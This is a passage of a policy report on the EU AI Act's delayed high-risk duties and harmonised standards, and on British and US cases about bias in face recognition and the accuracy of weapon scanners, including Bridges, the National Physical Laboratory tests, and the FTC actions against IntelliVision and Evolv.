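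The proposal had not become law when the amendment to the AI Act took effect in July 2026. That amendment moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, so the Act's requirements are still due to apply directly to high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2028. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where the law on a Section A product already gives equal protection, and it can then exempt that product from the overlapping AI Act requirements.

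Business organisations argued in a joint letter in March 2026 that AI should be regulated through existing safety laws in sectors that have them, to avoid overlapping and conflicting duties. The doctors' association warned that revising device law in this way could mean the Act's safeguards no longer apply. The business argument is reasonable where device law already requires the same evidence, for example on clinical performance. It is weaker on group bias, which reviewers can easily miss under a general duty to prove accuracy, as American device reviewers did with pulse oximeters. For machinery, the amendment requires replacement rules that reflect the Act's requirements by August 2028. Moving AI in medical devices to device law would be much easier to accept with the same condition.

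### Harmonised standards in late 2026

Technical standards will determine much of what the Act requires in practice, because the Act leaves many questions open. *Standardised bias?*, a 2025 essay, points out that Article 10 sets principles on bias but leaves much of the detail to the standards bodies. Meeting a standard cited in the Official Journal creates only a presumption of conformity, so an authority can still challenge the product.

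The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Its draft failed a vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN-CENELEC announced the finished version in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard became applicable on 14 October, after its citation in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

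| Subject | Document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; German public enquiry closed on 11 November |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft, dated November in its German edition |
| Data sets | prEN 18284 | Draft; consultation expected from September |
| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Unclear |

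The dates for risk and bias come from *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both from DIN, the German standards body. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that the drafts on bias and data were with the Commission and would probably go out for consultation in September.

Accuracy is the hardest to trace. In February, ETUC listed a draft on accuracy and robustness that was about to go to the Commission. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg, used the same number for a draft on transparency. The Luxembourg list included a standard for evaluating computer vision and an international one for language processing, but no general European standard on accuracy. The language standard could help test how well the hiring tool reads a CV, but it would be less useful for judging whether the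 tool picks good employees.

Following the quality management standard does not create a presumption that a provider's system meets the Act's requirements on bias or accuracy. A provider could have excellent procedures for recording its tests and still sell a tool that misses half the suitable applicants from one group.

The Commission cited the quality management standard about eight and a half months after its public enquiry ended. At that pace, it would cite the risk standard in late July 2027, four months before the duties begin for hiring tools, and the bias standard later still. Providers of hiring tools can assess themselves without any standard, but they would have to work out what counts as enough testing.

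DIN's summary of the bias draft refers to bias that the provider and the user do not want, "according to their specification of the AI system". If the final standard relies heavily on that specification, a provider could treat a gap between groups as an intended result of the job criteria and leave it out of the analysis. The provider would still have a duty under the Act to look for unlawful discrimination, but might gain a presumption of conformity that somebody else would have to rebut.

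Outsiders have few ways to check this before the standard is final. ETUC notes that ongoing projects are confidential, and DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft risk standard it released for public comment.

### The case for and against delay

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Union said in the amendment that it was postponing them mainly because standards and national authorities' preparations were late. Companies would otherwise have had to comply without standards to guide them, and in some countries without an authority to consult. The Commission estimated that the change would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs.

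The European Commission first proposed to start the duties once standards or other support tools were ready, and by fixed dates at the latest. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards arrived, while CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the bias standard is not finished. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the June vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

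Campaign groups and individual citizens disputed the need for any delay, and BEUC criticised it. Job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the safeguards, although equality and data protection law still protect them. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical, so the official estimate covers the delay's savings for companies but not any harm to the people assessed using the software.

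The rules for products already on sale may matter more than the 16-month delay. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of the hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without any assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A company could therefore avoid the assessment by launching early and making no significant design changes. It might also put off correcting a bias if the correction would be significant enough to bring the product under the Act.

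### Whether providers should judge their own products

EU product law has relied on self-assessment for decades, including for many toys and electrical goods. The provider knows the system best and can repeat its tests whenever the software changes, while a notified body would add cost and delay. The Act's drafters also doubted that existing certifiers, whose experience is in product safety, were ready to judge risks to fundamental rights. An inexperienced certifier could give a biased tool credibility by certifying it, and the PIP case shows that even an experienced one can approve a file that bears little relation to the product.

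The main objection is that the provider profits if its own system passes. The provider chooses the fairness measure, the threshold and the test group, and then decides whether the result is good enough. Toymakers have the same incentive, but a broken toy is easy to notice. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether the hiring software rejects similar people more often than others. Complaints are therefore likely to reveal much less about hiring tools than about toys.

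The critics have the better argument about evidence, but the defenders have the better one about capacity, because requiring a certificate for every hiring tool in 2027 would probably overwhelm the few bodies able to issue one. Authorities could instead choose tools at random and repeat the bias tests on applicants the provider has not seen. If they tested 60 tools and found no serious undeclared bias, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of tools on the market had such a bias. If they found several tools that did, the Commission would have good grounds to use its existing power under Article 43 to extend notified-body assessment to hiring tools and the other listed uses.

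## Claims of unbiased face recognition and accurate weapon detection, rejected after deployment

Courts and consumer-protection agencies usually examine a claim about a safeguard only after the product is in use, so they can't replace a review before deployment. But they publish their reasons, which weapons reviewers almost never do. Some of the clearest public rejections of unsupported claims about bias and weapon detection came from the Court of Appeal in London in 2020 and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2024. Both dealt with claims about group bias in face recognition, and the FTC also acted against Evolv, which advertised a scanner that could tell weapons from harmless objects.

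### Bridges and the duty to ask

South Wales Police used live face recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras filmed passers-by, and software from the Japanese company NEC compared each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If the similarity score passed a threshold, the software raised an alert, and an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, took the force to court.

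One of Bridges's arguments relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The lower court rejected the argument because nobody had shown that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The judges agreed that there was no proof of bias but thought the lower court had "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that an authority does not overlook information it ought to have. The authority must take reasonable steps to get that information and can't delegate this to a supplier.

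The force had relied on assurances from the supplier, NEC. An NEC manager stated that the training images included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but the company would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive. Without those details, Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, could not say whether the software was biased. The force obtained the manager's statement only after Bridges sued. The Court of Appeal accepted that the secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not release the police from their own duty.

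A police officer had also examined 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and had seen no sign of bias. The court found this inadequate because nobody knew who had walked past without an alert. Women accounted for 84 of the false alerts and men for 124, so women were about a third less likely than men to be wrongly flagged if they made up half the passers-by, but twice as likely if they made up only a quarter. The software deleted the data of people it did not match, which protected their privacy but made it impossible to compare the error rates.

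Having an officer review each alert did not satisfy the duty either. People make mistakes in identifying strangers, and checking individual alerts does not show the force whether the software is biased.

Bridges also won on privacy and data protection grounds. The court declared the force's use of the system unlawful but did not ban the technology or find the software biased. It also did not specify what counts as a reasonable step. Access to the training images would have helped less than the argument in court suggests, since software trained on a balanced set of faces can still make more errors on some groups. The police can check for such errors more directly by testing the software on people of known sex and ethnicity, which doesn't require the supplier's confidential information.

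### The 2023 tests

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police later commissioned such a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. About 400 volunteers and hired extras mixed with the crowds at five live deployments in London and Cardiff, and the testers then replayed the video against watchlists of different sizes (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*).

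At NEC's default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the list, it wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 people who were not on it. To look for bias, the testers used a list of 178,000 faces, because a longer list produces more false alerts. The software produced no false alerts at 0.64. At 0.6 it wrongly flagged seven participants, with no statistically significant difference between groups. At 0.58 and 0.56 it wrongly flagged significantly more Black participants than Asian or white ones. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where possible.

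Seven people are too few to show that the software treats the groups alike. Just over a quarter of the participants were Black, so unbiased software would be expected to flag about two Black people among the seven. If the software were twice as likely to flag Black people as others, the expected number would be about three. The study counted a system as equitable if the differences were not statistically significant, which is easier to achieve in a small test. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts for everyone, which is the stronger reason to do it.

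The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) read the study as confirming significant race and sex biases. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, emphasised that some settings showed no significant difference. Both readings fit the data because they refer to different thresholds.

The summary also reported no variation between groups when police search a database for the face of an unknown suspect. In that test, NEC's software put the right person at the top of the list every time, but every suspect was in the database. The test did not measure what happens when the suspect is absent, in which case any match the software returns is an innocent person.

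### Unequal false matches in the police database

British police forces make about 25,000 face searches a month in the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs. They use software from another company, Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software on the same volunteers, this time including 3,914 searches for people who were not in the test database of about 180,000 images.

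The table shows how often the software found the right person when that person was in the database, and how often it returned at least one wrong match when the person was not.

| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
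| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The size of the bias depends on the threshold and on whether it is measured as a gap or a ratio. At 0.70, the false-match rate for Black people is about four times the rate for white people, a gap of 39 percentage points. At 0.80, the gap is only 5.5 points, but the ratio is more than 100. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for white people probably reflects a single search out of about 1,600, but the difference between the groups is far too large to be chance.

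A simple model explains most of this pattern. The figures look roughly as if the best wrong match for a Black person scored, on average, 0.07 or 0.08 higher than the best wrong match for a white person. When the threshold is low, many wrong matches from both groups exceed it. As the threshold rises, wrong matches for white people fall below it sooner, so the ratio between the groups grows while the number of errors falls. Similarly, a small shift in pulse oximeter readings matters most near the level at which staff act.

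At 0.90 no false matches remain, but the software fails to find 13% of the Black people who are in the database, 9% of the white people and 2% of the Asian people. The two kinds of error shouldn't be added together, because a false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion, while a missed match may leave a crime unsolved.

The National Physical Laboratory also estimated which groups would appear as the top wrong match if the people in the searched images had the same demographic mix as those the police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the wrong matches, compared with about 1% of the arrests used in the estimate. White men would be 29%, compared with 69% of the arrests.

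### What the police did with the results

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, disclosed the results on 4 December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) attributed the bias to "a limited set of circumstances". It did not give the threshold the police use, but said that at this threshold the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where false matches were unequal.

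Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a possible match to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%, or from 14,000 to 3,500 at 25,000 searches a month.

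Some of the lost leads must have been correct, and losing those harms victims of crime. But the published figures don't show how many were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. The number of leads fell much more steeply in police use, which could mean that most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong person, or that blurred camera footage scores lower than the clear photographs in the test. The police would have to follow up a sample of the lost leads to find out.

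The Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigator check every match, and that it had bought a new algorithm with no significant bias at suitable settings. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Human checking is a safeguard, but it is difficult because the software has picked the most similar faces out of 19 million.

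The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was disappointed that it learned of the bias only a week before publication (ICO, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). Ministers had known since October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. Elected police commissioners concluded that forces had deployed the tool "without adequate safeguards in place" (APCC).

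*Bridges* only partly helps, because the equality duty concerns how an authority decides. Once the authority has properly considered the effects, it may decide how much weight to give them. The police asked about bias, received an answer and went back to the lower threshold. The duty to ask does not by itself oblige an authority to act on the answer, though a court might still find that the police had not considered the matter properly or that the practice was unlawful indirect discrimination.

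### British decisions in 2026

In April 2026 the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, had been stopped after the system matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The court found that the policy set clear enough limits. The claimants did not bring a challenge under the equality duty, so the judgment does not affect the ruling on that duty in *Bridges*.

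Essex Police paused its live system that year because of a test it had commissioned. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the cameras. The system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants, so a wanted white person had a better chance of walking past unnoticed. False alerts were rare, but four of the six people wrongly identified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. With an unbiased system, that would happen about 4% of the time.

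The National Physical Laboratory had tested the same technology and found a similar pattern in correct matches, but it was not statistically significant. A police force that had only that study could have concluded there was no problem. Essex has since revised its procedures and said it was confident enough to resume using the technology.

In November the police inspectorate reported on searches of stored images. It found that some investigators did not know a match is only a lead, not evidence, and that officers relied too heavily on matches in a few cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays The Guardian's account. These findings weaken the Home Office's argument that human checks prevent the bias from affecting investigations.

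The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises legislation and an independent body with power to enforce standards. Until these exist, British police need no outside approval like the assessment the EU's AI Act will require for some biometric systems.

### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision sold face-recognition software for uses such as home security. It advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was among the most accurate on the market and was trained on millions of faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for its claims about bias and accuracy, and that its claim about the training data was false.

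The company had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, and then made altered copies, which The Record calls "variants". Copies with different lighting or angles can make software more robust, but they don't add new people to the training data. The number of training faces is also weak evidence of fairness, for the same reason as NEC's assurances in *Bridges*. The FTC's complaint cited more direct evidence from tests by the US standards agency NIST, in which the error rates of IntelliVision's algorithms varied with people's sex and region of birth.

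No test can prove that bias is exactly zero. Tests that find no bias could at most support the useful but less marketable claim that the false-match rate is below some limit for every group, at one threshold and for one kind of image.

The word "bias" is also ambiguous. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the case but did not accept that unequal error rates are necessarily a bias. He reasoned that because IntelliVision had not defined the word, the company needed evidence for the meanings customers would reasonably give it. This seems right, since a company that means equal false-match rates can say so and then has to prove only that.

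The FTC's order, made final in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or its performance across groups. The company can make claims about either only if it has competent and reliable testing to support them, which in such orders means objective tests by qualified people using methods that experts in the field accept. The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge ruled on the evidence.

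### Evolv's weapon scanner

Evolv's scanners use sensors and software to screen people who walk through without emptying their pockets. The company told schools that the scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings, making them faster and cheaper to run than metal detectors. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that these claims were false or unsupported.

Its complaint described a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022 and a student was then stabbed with it. After staff raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate rose to about 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to search about 500 harmless bags each morning. The scanners had also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. Evolv could truthfully have claimed few false alarms at one setting or better knife detection at another, but it advertised both at once.

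The BBC had already reported in 2022 that when a test centre at the University of Southern Mississippi carried large knives through a scanner 24 times, the scanner missed 42% of them. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%, but even 22% is hard to reconcile with a promise to detect weapons.

False alarms also outnumber correct ones where weapons are rare. New York's police tried the scanners in subway stations in 2024. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, so only about 9% of the alarms were correct.

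The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about its scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless items, or about their false alarms, speed or staffing costs. Some schools also gained the right to cancel their multi-year contracts. Evolv paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. It said the inquiry was about its past marketing language, not the system's value to security. The FTC did not find the scanners useless or order their removal from schools, but schools that bought them because of the marketing had little else to judge them by.

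### A buyer's duty and a seller's duty

The FTC's cases rest on a rule it has applied since a 1972 decision about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, which is that a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The amount of evidence required depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing and what experts consider reasonable. A claim can break the rule even if later tests show it to be true, because customers paid for the company's knowledge that it was true, and the company did not have that knowledge.

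In both Britain and the United States, the challenger can win without proving that the product is biased. Bridges had to show that the police had failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether it was, and the FTC has to show that the seller lacked adequate evidence for its claims. This matters because outsiders seldom have the software or data to prove bias themselves.

The seller's duty applies only to claims, which is a large gap, because a company that never mentions bias needs no evidence about it. Under the equality duty, the police have to ask about bias whether or not the supplier mentions it, but that duty binds only public bodies and those carrying out public functions. It doesn't apply to a British shop that buys the same software, though the shop has other legal duties.

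US regulators have sometimes acted against the buyers of these systems too. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, a case that The Record mentions alongside IntelliVision's. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before its staff used it to follow and accuse shoppers.

The two duties work best together. A police force could refuse to buy software unless the contract states the false-match and missed-match rates for each group, at the threshold the force will use and on images like its own. The supplier would then need evidence for those rates, and the force could check them. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that all forces should routinely test for bias, including bias from who is on the watchlist, which no supplier can measure in advance.
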